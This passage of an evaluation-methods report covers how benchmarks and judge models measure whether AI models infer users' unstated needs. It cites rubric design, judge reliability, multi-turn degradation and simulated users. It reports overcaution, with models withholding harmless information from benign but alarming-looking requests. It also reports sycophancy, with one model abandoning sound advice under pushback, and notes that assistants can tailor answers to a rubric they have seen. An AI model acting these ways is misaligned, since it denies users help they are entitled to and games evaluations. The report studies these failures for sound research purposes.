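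The example also shows two weaknesses. The first is that some criteria overlap. The answer gets the lowest mark for both "preferred format" and "visual learning style" because it has no diagram. A single diagram that raised both marks to 5 would add 4 × 10/92, or 0.43, to the score. "Analogy and metaphor use" and "gardening growth analogies" overlap in the same way. A rubric's author can catch such overlaps by checking whether an answer could pass one criterion and fail the other. The second weakness is in the marking. The judge gave full marks for "familiarity with basic algebra" to an answer that sets up and solves equations, although the woman's own level on that attribute was only 2.

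It is also unclear whether the models chose the right attributes. Three graduate students judged which of 20 attributes were relevant in each of 20 cases, and their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.463). The paper's appendix gives 61.5% as the students' average agreement with their own majority vote, but that average can't be below 66.7%, because at least two of three people always agree on a yes-or-no choice. If 61.5% is how often the model's selection matched the majority, the model did little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

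### What PrefDisco found

Li and colleagues ran each model three times on each case. In the baseline run it saw only the problem. In the discovery run it could question a simulated user, who answered truthfully but volunteered nothing, for up to five turns. In the oracle run it received all the preferences at the start. They then calculated how much of the possible gain the model achieved by asking:

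$$100\times\frac{\text{discovery}-\text{baseline}}{\text{oracle}-\text{baseline}}.$$

With scores of 2.8 for the baseline, 3.2 for discovery and 4.0 for the oracle, the result is 33. A negative result means the user would have been better off with the generic answer.

The 21 models, all now superseded, did poorly. Results were negative for 61 (29.0%) of the 210 combinations of model and test, although six of these were within one point of zero. The best result was 40.3, so no model achieved half of its possible gain on any test. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better (correlation 0.445).

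Personalising also made answers less accurate. The models solved 65.2% of problems in the baseline run, 61.8% when they knew the preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. A rubric that covers only preferences would not measure this loss, so a tester has to score correctness as well.

### Scoring the task and the needs separately

*PersonaChatBench* keeps the two scores separate. It has 806 tasks in six areas, including coding, health and customer service, and covers 20 much more recent models. In coding, for example, a task succeeds if the program passes its tests, and a judge separately decides whether the assistant met the user's needs. Most of these "needs" are what this report calls preferences, such as wanting a worked example or plain language.

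The judge considers only needs the user expressed during the conversation and assigns each need one of seven verdicts. The examples below use the counsellor's dislike of phone apps.

| Verdict | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 1 | The counsellor mentions the dislike, and the assistant picks a machine with a dial |
| Partially satisfied | 0.5 | It picks a machine that needs the app only for setting up |
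| Not satisfied | 0 | It picks a machine that works only with an app |
| Not disclosed | none | The counsellor never mentions apps |
| No response opportunity | none | The counsellor mentions apps in the last message, and the conversation ends |
| Not observable | none | The assistant replies, but nothing shows how the machine works |
| Inapplicable | none | The case's author ruled this need out in advance |

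The score is the average of the credits, excluding the last four verdicts. The judge must quote both the request and the response. A user's thanks don't count as evidence of satisfaction, and an assistant gets no credit for pleasing the user with false claims.

Leaving undisclosed needs out of the score is fair when measuring how well an assistant responds to what people tell it, but in a test of need inference it lets an assistant benefit from not asking. In the health conversations, GPT-6 Sol scored 98.5 out of 100 on needs, but that score covers only 291 of 1,000 conversations. It scored 41.0 for covering the questions the case called for. A tester can keep the verdict "not disclosed" but should record whether a question would have brought the need out. If so, the failure to ask should count in the assistant's score for gathering information.

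The coding results show that an assistant can pass a task's tests without fully meeting the user's needs. In 4,594 conversations, the program passed its tests and the judge could score at least one need. In 2,014 of these (43.8%), the assistant left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. The share ranged from 24.4% for Kimi K3 to 56.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The 43.8% isn't an estimate for coding in general. The researchers chose 46 of the 100 coding problems because two earlier models had passed their tests while leaving a need unmet. Only 42.7% of the planned conversations with these users received a needs score. A single half-met need is enough for a conversation to count toward the 43.8%, and some of the misses are minor. For one simulated user, who wants concrete examples and a supportive tone, the most common failure was not acknowledging that the problem was difficult.

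An assistant can also please the user while doing the task worse. In a financial conversation, the client objected to GPT-6 Astra's recommendation without offering new facts, and Astra withdrew it. Astra received full credit on all of the client's expressed needs, but the score for its advice fell from 64.8 to 53.4. A judge that scored only needs would have rewarded Astra for giving in.

### Keeping style and the rubric out of the way

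A judge may reward an assistant for matching the user's tone, and an assistant that has seen the rubric can tailor its answer to it. Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *ProactBench* to prevent both. It measures whether an assistant acts on needs the user implied but did not state. In one dialogue, a user who has finished preparing an installation mentions loading the car after work. One assistant wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the projector stand and extension cord last, because the user will need them first.

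The test uses several language models, each with limited information:

- A planner writes the rubric for a turn before the assistant answers. It knows who the user is but not the user's communication style.
- Another model plays the user and puts the planner's instructions into words, in one of 24 styles that range from terse to chatty.
- The assistant sees only the conversation.
- The judge sees the conversation, the rubric and the answer, but no description of the user. It has to support every score with an exact quotation from the answer.

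The planner also reveals at most one important detail per message, so that the assistant has to identify it rather than summarise a list. Writing the rubric first prevents the judge from fitting its criteria to an answer it has already read. Style still has some influence, because the model that drafted each conversation's plan knew the style and the judge can see the tone of the user's messages.

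Harfi and colleagues tested 16 models at 624 points in 198 dialogues. The hardest task was to add something useful after the user had finished, as in the packing example. GPT-5.5, since replaced, had the highest pass rate, at 37.2%. In a sample of failures from eight models, 44% were generic closing remarks and 45% repeated work the assistant had already delivered. A judge that favors polite or long answers could easily pass both kinds of failure.

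They also checked whether people want what the rubric rewards. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubric for this task, the hardest, before it answered, and people preferred the resulting answers to its ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons. This is good evidence for the rubric, but it doesn't show that the judge applies the rubric correctly.

### Predicting satisfaction from a profile

A tester can train a model to predict which answer a particular user would like, instead of writing criteria for each case. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *UXBench Pro*, using logs from a Chinese AI assistant. Each user has a profile with seven parts: how often they like or dislike answers, age group, price range of their device, use of AI, stage of life, type of region and schooling. They trained the model on cases in which a user had asked the assistant to try again, assuming that the later answer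 was better.

They then compared judges on 800 pairs of answers for which the logs indicated the user's preference. They sorted the pairs into four groups of 200 by what made the preferred answer better. The table shows how often people and judges picked the preferred answer without seeing the profile, and how much seeing it changed the judges' accuracy on average. A judge that guessed would be right half the time.

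| What the preferred answer did better | People | Trained judge | Best of 18 general models | Average effect of the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the user's current state | 87.0% | 86.5% | 76.5% | −0.7 points |
| Inferred the underlying need | 80.2% | 80.5% | 69.5% | −1.9 points |
| Suited the user's preferred style | 80.7% | 62.0% | 67.5% | +10.7 points |
| Respected a long-term preference | 82.9% | 78.5% | 65.0% | +1.7 points |

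On pairs where the choice depended on the user's underlying need, the general models scored between 47.5% and 69.5%, so many popular judges were only slightly better than guessing. The trained judge did as well as people. Part of its advantage may come from learning the assumption that people prefer the answer they get on a second try, which also helped to produce the test. People themselves disagreed with the user's apparent choice about one time in five, so there is a limit to how far any outside judge can be trusted.

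The profile helped in judging the style of answers, but not whether they met the user's need. This makes sense, because it is hard to infer why a counsellor wants a white noise machine from their age, phone and home town. A profile is therefore a poor substitute for a hidden need written into the test case.

Showing the judge the user's profile can change which answer wins. Hong and colleagues had assistants answer with and without the profile. A judge that couldn't see the profile preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When the judge could see it, the share fell to 54.8%, although the answers were the same. Researchers who publish a score should therefore state exactly what information the judge had. Reversing the order of the answers also changed 9.3% of verdicts in a pilot study, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

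### How well judges agree with people and each other

*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models' ratings with people's on how agents interact with users, for example how often an agent asks for confirmation. Five volunteers rated 20 conversations. The correlation between their average ratings and the models' ranged from 0.52 to 0.78, depending on which aspect of the interaction they rated. With only 20 conversations, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Correlation also doesn't measure how strict the judge is. A judge that gave every answer one point more than people did would still have a correlation of 1. The conversations were about using software tools, so the figures may not apply to advice.

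Li and colleagues also measured how closely four judge models agreed with each other. The reliability of a single judge was only 0.49–0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement, but the average of all four reached about 0.80–0.85. This is roughly what a standard formula predicts. If one judge has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ judges has reliability

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For $r=0.5$, averaging the scores of two judges gives a reliability of 0.67, four give 0.80 and eight give 0.89. Averaging reduces the effect of each judge's quirks but doesn't remove errors they share. If all four judges like a warm answer about sleep when the user needs something else, they will agree with each other and still be wrong about the need.

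Harfi and colleagues had people grade answers with the same rubrics as their judge. On 45 answers with at least three human ratings, the judge matched the majority exactly in 29 cases (64.4%) and was within one step on the pass, partial, fail scale in 42. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.59 overall. It was highest (0.79) for help after the task was finished and lowest (0.40) for inferring an unstated need from a single detail, the part closest to this report's topic. Each figure comes from only a small number of answers.

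The choice of judge also affects how far ahead the leading model appears. When GPT-5.4 judged the answers using rubrics it had written, GPT-5.5 led the next model by 25.5 points on help after the task was finished. On a sample of 50 dialogues, the lead shrank to 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 points with Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 stayed first each time, but the original margin exaggerates its lead.

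### Making the judge find the fault

A judge can prefer the right conversation for the wrong reason. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, therefore generate pairs of conversations in which one contains a single planted fault. The judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the faulty turn and names the type of fault from a list of seven. Picking the better conversation by guesswork succeeds half the time. If the conversation has five turns, guessing all three parts succeeds with probability

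$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac15\times\tfrac17=\tfrac1{70},$$

or 1.4%.

One of the seven faults is close to premature commitment. The user asks an ambiguous question, and the assistant picks one meaning and answers confidently without asking. In the better conversation, the assistant responds to an ambiguous question by asking what the user means. Each fault makes up roughly a seventh of the pairs, and the weakest judges named this one about 15 percentage points too rarely, so they can hardly have named it at all. They labelled far too many faults as evasion instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 21 judges, used every label within two percentage points of its true share.

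When GPT-5.5 generated the conversations, it ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus generated them, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose to third, while the order of the other judges hardly changed. A tester should therefore use different models to write cases and judge answers. Labels based on planted faults are also imperfect. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label.

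This method needs an answer with a known fault, so it can test judges but can't replace them. It also suggests a simple way to check any rubric, which is to spoil one thing in a good answer and see whether the judge lowers the score for that criterion.

### Whether to show the judge the hidden need

A judge that knows the user's hidden need can mistake a lucky answer for one that shows understanding. For example, an assistant might ask the counsellor nothing, assume the problem is poor sleep, and recommend a plain machine with a dial, placed just outside the bedroom door, "where the noise comes from". The counsellor does need a plain machine just outside a door, but it is an office door. The judge may still give the answer full marks because the machine and its position match the case, even though the assistant misunderstood the need.

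A judge that hasn't read the case can make the opposite mistake and accept an answer that misses what the user needs. For example, if the user asks for a white noise machine, the judge has no reason to object to a friendly, well-organised answer about sleep. Even if the user gave a clue, such as "people wait right outside my door", the judge has to make the same inference as the assistant and may miss the clue for the same reason, especially if both are the same model.

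*PersonaChatBench* handles this by giving its judge the list of needs but letting it count only those the user has expressed. That rule is too strict for need inference, because an assistant that correctly infers the purpose from a clue deserves credit. No experiment described here compares the same judge with and without access to the hidden need, so the size of either error is unknown.

Splitting the work between two judges would reduce both errors:

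1. One judge reads the dialogue and the answer without the hidden need. It writes down the purpose that the answer serves and quotes the user's words that support it.
2. Another judge reads the hidden need, the preferences and the answer, but not the dialogue. It marks how well the answer would serve this user.
3. A person or program compares the purpose from step 1 with the hidden need.

For the lucky answer, the judge in step 1 would write "sleep" but find no quotation to support it, and the judge in step 2 would give the advice a high mark. The answer should keep its marks for the solution, because the counsellor still benefits from it, but earn none for inference.

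### A rubric for the white noise machine

Suppose the assistant has asked what the machine is for, and the counsellor has said that people in the waiting room must not overhear. The counsellor has also said that it must run all day and that another app would be a nuisance. The assistant never asked about price. Here are two invented answers:

> **Answer A.** What a thoughtful way to care for your clients! Gentle sound can make a counselling room feel safe as soon as someone sits down. I'd choose a machine with rain and ocean sounds, a simple dial and continuous play, for about 45 dollars. I'd put it on the shelf beside your chair and keep the volume low, so that it soothes without distracting.

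> **Answer B.** Buy a plain machine that has a dial and runs until you switch it off. It should cost about 70 dollars. Put it in the waiting room beside your office door, not in the office. Have a colleague talk in the office while you sit outside, and turn the machine up until you can't follow the words.

The judge scores each criterion 1 or 0 and must quote the words that justify the score. An answer that fails on either purpose or running time fails overall.

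| Criterion | What earns the mark | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (gate) | The advice aims to stop people in the waiting room from following the conversation | 0: "so that it soothes" | 1: "until you can't follow the words" |
| Running time (gate) | The machine runs all day | 1: "continuous play" | 1: "until you switch it off" |
| Placement | Outside the office, near the people waiting | 0: "beside your chair" | 1: "in the waiting room" |
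| Controls | No app | 1: "a simple dial" | 1: "with a dial" |
| Price | Under 60 dollars | 1: "about 45 dollars" | 0: "about 70 dollars" |
| Check | The user learns how to test the result | 0: nothing to quote | 1: "have a colleague talk" |
| **Average without gates** | | **0.50** | **0.83** |
| **Score with gates** | | **0** | **0.83** |

Answer A meets all three of the counsellor's preferences, but people in the waiting room would still hear the sessions. Without the gate, it would still earn half marks. Purpose and placement are separate criteria because an assistant could understand the need for privacy and still put the machine on the counsellor's desk, and that error needs a different correction from missing the need for privacy.

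Whether to score the price limit is a judgement call. PersonaChatBench's rules would exclude it as "not disclosed", which would give Answer B full marks. But under the script, the simulated counsellor would state a price limit to any assistant that asked, so the lost mark is fair in a test of need inference. Equal weights, however, make the loss larger than a mild preference deserves.

Before using the rubric on real transcripts, the tester can test the judge by moving the machine in Answer B from the waiting room to the counsellor's desk and changing nothing else. The judge should lower only the mark for placement. If the marks for controls or running time also fall, the judge is grading its general impression of the answer.

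## Separating a misread need from other causes of failure

An assistant may score low on a rubric because it misread the need, understood the need but found a poor solution, or lost track of something the user said earlier. The score alone doesn't show which. Reading the transcript helps, but it can't show what the assistant would have done if it had understood the need. To find out, a tester reruns the case with one difficulty removed and measures how much the score rises.

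### Telling the assistant the need

In the **need-given condition**, the assistant learns the true need at the start and everything else stays the same. The counsellor's opening message might become "Can you recommend a white noise machine? People in my waiting room mustn't overhear my sessions." The assistant would still have to ask about running time, controls and price.

Here is an invented result for 100 ordinary dialogues:

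| | Solution succeeds | Solution fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant finds the need | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Assistant misses the need | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The assistant finds the need in 60% of dialogues. Its solutions succeed in 80% of those and 20% of the rest, so overall success is

$$0.6\times 0.8+0.4\times 0.2=0.48+0.08=0.56.$$

Eight of the 56 points come from luck. For example, an assistant may wrongly assume that the user sleeps poorly, yet recommend a machine that also suits an office. Suppose success is 80% in the need-given condition. Misreading then accounts for 80 − 56 = 24 points of failure. The other 20 points remain even when the assistant knows the need, so better questions about purpose won't remove them.

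How much misreading a need lowers the success rate depends on the test case as well as the assistant. If most machines in the catalogue suited every purpose, solutions might succeed in 60% of the dialogues where the assistant missed the need. Misreading would then lower the success rate by only 8 points, even though the assistant understood no more than before.

The subtraction assumes that telling the assistant the need changes nothing else, which is rarely quite true. An assistant that asks about the need may learn other details from the reply, such as "I see clients from eight to six". If it is told the need, it may not ask and so miss those details, which would make the need-given score too low. The sentence stating the need could also prompt a more careful answer whatever its content, which would make the score too high.

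The 80% success rate from the dialogues where the assistant found the need is not a safe substitute for the extra run, because those dialogues may contain the easier cases. If success in the need-given condition were only 70%, misreading would account for 14 points rather than 24.

Further runs can divide up the remaining 20 points. The scores are again invented.

| Run | What the user tells the assistant | Success | Cause of the difference from the row above |
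|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | the request, then answers to questions | 56% | |
| Need given | the need at the start, then answers to questions | 80% | misreading the need |
| Preferences volunteered | the need at the start, then one preference per message | 85% | not asking about preferences |
| One message | the need and all preferences at once | 95% | losing the thread |

The last 5 points are failures of the solution, such as picking a machine with a timer for someone who has just asked for one without a timer. The shares depend on the order of the runs, because knowing the preferences may help only an assistant that also knows the need. They also depend on the model. *LUMINA* (2026) gives agents the correct output of one skill at a time, such as planning, and finds that the benefit varies with model size.

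### The same task in one message or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much models lose when the same information arrives gradually. (The study first appeared in 2025, and its 15 models are long superseded.) They took 90 to 120 tasks of each of six kinds: code, database queries, calls to software tools, maths, captions for tables and summaries. Each model did each task ten times in each of three forms:

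- the original instruction in one message
- the same instruction as a list of short pieces, still in one message
- the pieces in separate messages, with GPT-4o mini playing the user

In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on his home, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, with separate messages than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths. Rewording explains little of the drop, because the list in one message scored 95.1% as high as the original. The scoring favoured the separate messages, since a model could try an answer after each one and keep its best score.

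A misread need is unlikely to explain the drop either, because the first message always states the general aim. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on their own wrong answers.

They also split the drop into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score on a task over the ten runs, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. With separate messages, a good run and a bad run of the same task differed by about 50 points on average.

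The small fall in aptitude means that a good run usually remained possible, though it may have become much less likely. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, and on those a model has an aptitude of 100 if at least two of its ten runs succeed. A model that goes from ten successes to five therefore keeps its full aptitude, and the whole loss counts as unreliability.

### Newer models

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python code.

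*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* adapts 414 of the same tasks and includes newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Its eight models averaged 91.7% when one message contained all the information and 55.4% when it was spread across several. The paper scores only the final answer, so models get no credit for a better earlier attempt, which may hide some progress. Code was again the exception, with Luna falling only from 96% to 93% on code but from 94% to 43% on database queries. Adding two messages that clarified a requirement without changing it lowered the eight-model average by another 4.4 points.

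Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, also tested Luna on Laban and colleagues' tasks and found a gap of 13.7 points, compared with about 30 points for the same model in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. Li and colleagues include captions and summaries, where scores tend to fall less, but this probably explains only part of the difference. As with UserBench, published figures can't replace running both forms in one's own set-up.

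The comparison also needs the same tasks in both forms. In *ToolTurns*, opening requests score 2 to 16 points higher than the second follow-up in the same dialogue. But the follow-ups are different requests, and the judge isn't shown the results of the assistant's earlier searches, so a correct answer that reuses them may look unsupported. If an assistant searches for documents, splitting the question can also change what it finds. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) separates this effect from losing track of the conversation.

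### Restoring the thread

If an assistant has lost the thread, restating the facts should help. In Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, users add details, change them or move on to a related task. GPT-5.5 answered 80% of a set of database questions correctly when each came in one message, and 65% when the user had switched tasks twice on the way. Adding a correct summary of the user's current intent to every message raised this to 75%. By this measure, 10 of the 15 lost points came from not keeping track of what the user wanted, and the other 5 remained even when the model knew. (There were only 100 questions, so the 5 points could easily be noise.)

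This is close to a need-given run, and closer than *Hear2Act*'s label, which showed whether the user was content but not what they wanted. But a summary both corrects a misreading and repeats facts the model may have forgotten. Tack and colleagues separately asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted after each message in maths conversations. It was right 98% of the time after the user had added details twice, but only 82% of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

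An assistant's own earlier replies may distract it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* removed them from maths conversations and recovered part of the lost performance. Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 22 points for calls to software tools but fell by 13 points for code, where the earlier replies presumably contained useful work. This control can show whether earlier replies are causing a failure, but deleting them doesn't help on every task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that models can learn to close most of the gap from the answers they give when a request is complete.

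### Harmless needs behind alarming requests

*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) compares several such runs in a benchmark called CarryOnBench, which covers 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, the user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course. Each request has a checklist of about 18 items covering the harmless information the user needs. The table shows the share of items that models provided.

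| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at once | Dialogue with clarification | Dialogue without clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 48.6% |

Stating the purpose raises GPT-5.4's score by about 32 points, so misreading the request accounts for that much of its shortfall. The model still falls another 37 points short when it knows the purpose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models withhold information because they misinterpret the user, not because they lack knowledge. That fits the 32 points, but the experiment can't show why the other 37 are missing.

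Thirteen of the 14 models provided more information in a dialogue with clarifications than when the user stated the purpose at once, but they also had more chances to do so. An item earns credit if it appears in any reply, and the dialogues average four replies, whereas stating the purpose at once gets only one. The last column is a fairer comparison because it also has several replies, but the user only complains, rephrases or says things like "I see". GPT-5.4 scores about 23 points higher with clarifications than in that column. A useful additional run would be a dialogue that opens with the purpose and then continues for several turns.

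The need-given condition can underestimate the most a model can do. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 25.2% when the purpose was stated at once, but 52.5% when it was clarified over several turns. More replies alone can't explain the difference, because without clarification the model reached only 15.3%. Perhaps it responded more cautiously when the explanation came in the same message as the alarming request.

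Clarification also led to riskier answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5.4's average harm score rose from 1.4 for the first reply to 2.7 for the worst reply in a dialogue with clarification. The worst reply in a dialogue without clarification averaged 2.1, so part of the rise comes from counting the worst of several replies.

### Whether the assistant uses a correct inference

An assistant may infer the need correctly and then ignore it. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the inference and the solution separately. Its 390 cases involve users whose requests rest on a false belief. For example, a programmer sees an error message, assumes a software package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in the wrong environment.

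In one run, the model answers separate prompts about the user's belief, the user's background and the solution. In another, a single prompt tells it to infer the belief and background first and use them in its solution. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's scores out of 100, averaged over four subject areas:

| Run | Belief | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 45.6 | 24.4 |
| One prompt | 54.6 | 37.5 |
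| One prompt and ten turns of earlier dialogue | 69.1 | 68.4 |

Asking the model to reason step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs gave a solution score of only 26.0, so more reasoning alone doesn't explain the 13-point gain from the single prompt. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gain to connecting the inference to the solution. But the belief score also rose by 9 points, so part of the gain may have come from a better inference rather than better use of the same one. Including earlier dialogue raised the solution score by a further 31 points and the belief score by about 14, but that dialogue presumably also contained facts about the problem itself.

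Ruan and colleagues also gave models the user's true belief and background, which generally improved solutions. Giving models a different user's belief and background made solutions worse on average, which shows that the benefit doesn't come from simply adding any text about a user. This isn't a neutral comparison, though, because false information can mislead. In the white noise case, a tester could instead add a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the colour of the office walls.

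In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that better inference doesn't reliably lead to better predictions. They tested seven open models, all now old. In one task, the model sees 50 film ratings by one person, works out which of four types of viewer the person is and predicts their rating of another film. *BayesBench* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (the worst possible).

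| Model | Error about the type of viewer | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at recognising the viewer but worse at predicting the rating. Some models predicted better when the prompt stated the type they had inferred themselves, so they had evidently made a useful inference without fully applying it.

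A similar run would work for needs. Before the final recommendation, the tester asks the assistant to write down what it thinks the machine is for. If it writes "privacy in the waiting room" but recommends a bedside machine in the ordinary run, it probably needs help applying what it knows rather than more questions to ask. The tester should ask this in a copy of the dialogue, because the BASIS results suggest that being asked can change the answer.

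### Repeated runs and uncertainty

All these comparisons subtract one score from another, and the difference is less certain than it looks. If the scores of 56% and 80% each came from one run of 100 cases, and the two runs used different cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point difference would be about ±12 points.

Using the same cases in both runs usually helps. Suppose $b$ cases succeed only when the assistant knows the need and $c$ succeed only in the ordinary run. With $n$ cases, the standard error of the gap is

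$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If $b$ is 26 and $c$ is 2, the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval is about ±9. Misreading then accounts for between about 15 and 33 points. This range shows that misreading matters, but it is too wide to tell whether misreading accounts for more or less than the 20 points of other failures.

Repeating each case reduces the noise from the model's randomness but can't make up for having few cases. Suppose half of the variation in success comes from differences between cases and half from chance. For a success rate of 56% on 100 cases, ten runs per case would narrow the interval from about ±10 points to ±7. One run on each of 1,000 cases would narrow it to ±3. *Found in Conversation* notes this limit in its own results, which average ten runs but have only about 100 instructions per task. Repeats still help because without them a tester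 can't distinguish a case that always fails from one that fails half the time.

A bootstrap gives an interval that allows for both sources of variation:

1. Draw cases at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same case to appear more than once.
2. For each case drawn, keep all its runs in both conditions.
3. Calculate the gap.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

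Tests still need repeated runs when the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) is set to zero. Laban and colleagues found an unreliability of about 30 points at that setting when information came in pieces. Li and colleagues ran 60 of their edited dialogues three times each at temperature zero. In 17 of them, whether the edit helped, harmed or made no difference varied between runs.

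Testers should also include cases that succeeded the first time. When Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in dialogues on pass-or-fail tasks, 51% of the dialogues that had failed now succeeded, but 15% of those that had succeeded now failed. The original successes outnumbered the original failures by more than two to one. Across all tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points.

Some failures will also disappear in any second run. If an assistant succeeds on a case half the time, telling it what the user needs will appear to fix half of its failures even if the information is useless. Rerunning the failed dialogues unchanged as well helps correct for this. Li and colleagues did so for 40 dialogues with a small Qwen model, and found that replacing a single earlier reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than an unchanged rerun did.

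## Checking simulated users against real people

Most of the experiments so far, including the controlled reruns, measure how an assistant does with a simulated user. To draw conclusions about real counsellors, a tester needs evidence that counsellors behave enough like the simulated user for the result to hold.

How closely simulated users must match real people depends on the claim. To claim that an assistant identifies what 70% of users need, evaluators need simulated users who are as hard to understand as real ones. Ranking two assistants requires less realism, because a simulator that adds ten points to both scores doesn't change their order. But the ranking can be wrong if the simulator helps one kind of assistant more than another.

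### How objections can reverse a ranking

Suppose the three purposes of the white noise machine are equally likely. One assistant always guesses "sleep" and revises its guess if the user objects. Another asks where the machine will stand and finds the need in 80% of cases. If users object to a share $r$ of wrong guesses, and an objection always leads the guessing assistant to the correct purpose, it finds the need in $\tfrac13+\tfrac23 r$ of cases.

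| Wrong guesses that users object to | Assistant that guesses | Assistant that asks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 53% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 93% | 80% |

The assistant that guesses scores 13 points higher than the other when a simulated user objects to 90% of wrong guesses, but 13 points lower with people who object to half of them. Disclosure affects the two assistants' scores more evenly, since a counsellor who mentions the waiting room in the opening message gives both the information they need.

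A simulator can therefore follow its script perfectly and still give misleading results. If it never makes the error of ungrounded confirmation, it corrects every wrong guess, but some real people let wrong guesses stand. It must also accept right guesses about as often as people do, because a simulator that objects to everything would lead the assistant to abandon right guesses too. Testers need separate rates for correcting wrong guesses and accepting right ones, because a single average can hide a large error in each.

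### The same tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' flight bookings and shop orders. The people all lived in the United States and played the customer by following written instructions. Three people did each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2.

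People gave less information per message than GPT-4o did. When the agent asked a customer with a faulty air purifier for identification, the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote polite full sentences and finished in three. Overall, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

The simulators were also more cooperative than people when something went wrong. In one airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and asked for three bags on a booking that the agent had just described as a different trip. A simulated user who goes along with an error like this can leave a wrong guess about a need uncorrected. But the statistics on pushback are weaker than those on disclosure, because Zhou and colleagues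 counted words such as "unacceptable" across whole conversations without checking whether the agent had made an error. Their figures therefore don't measure how often people object to a wrong guess.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, most of which made its work easier. With four models trained to imitate people, it completed a smaller share of tasks than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions. That seems likely, since some of them began conversations as if they were the customer service agent.

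Simulated ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent was by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, and thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. They may have been wrong in some of these cases, because customers can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

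A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulators match people, using an index that combines behaviour, task success and ratings. People's agreement with each other scores 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. On 50 tasks, they also told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, which is closer to how people behave, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, about twice the human rate.

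### Objecting to the right things

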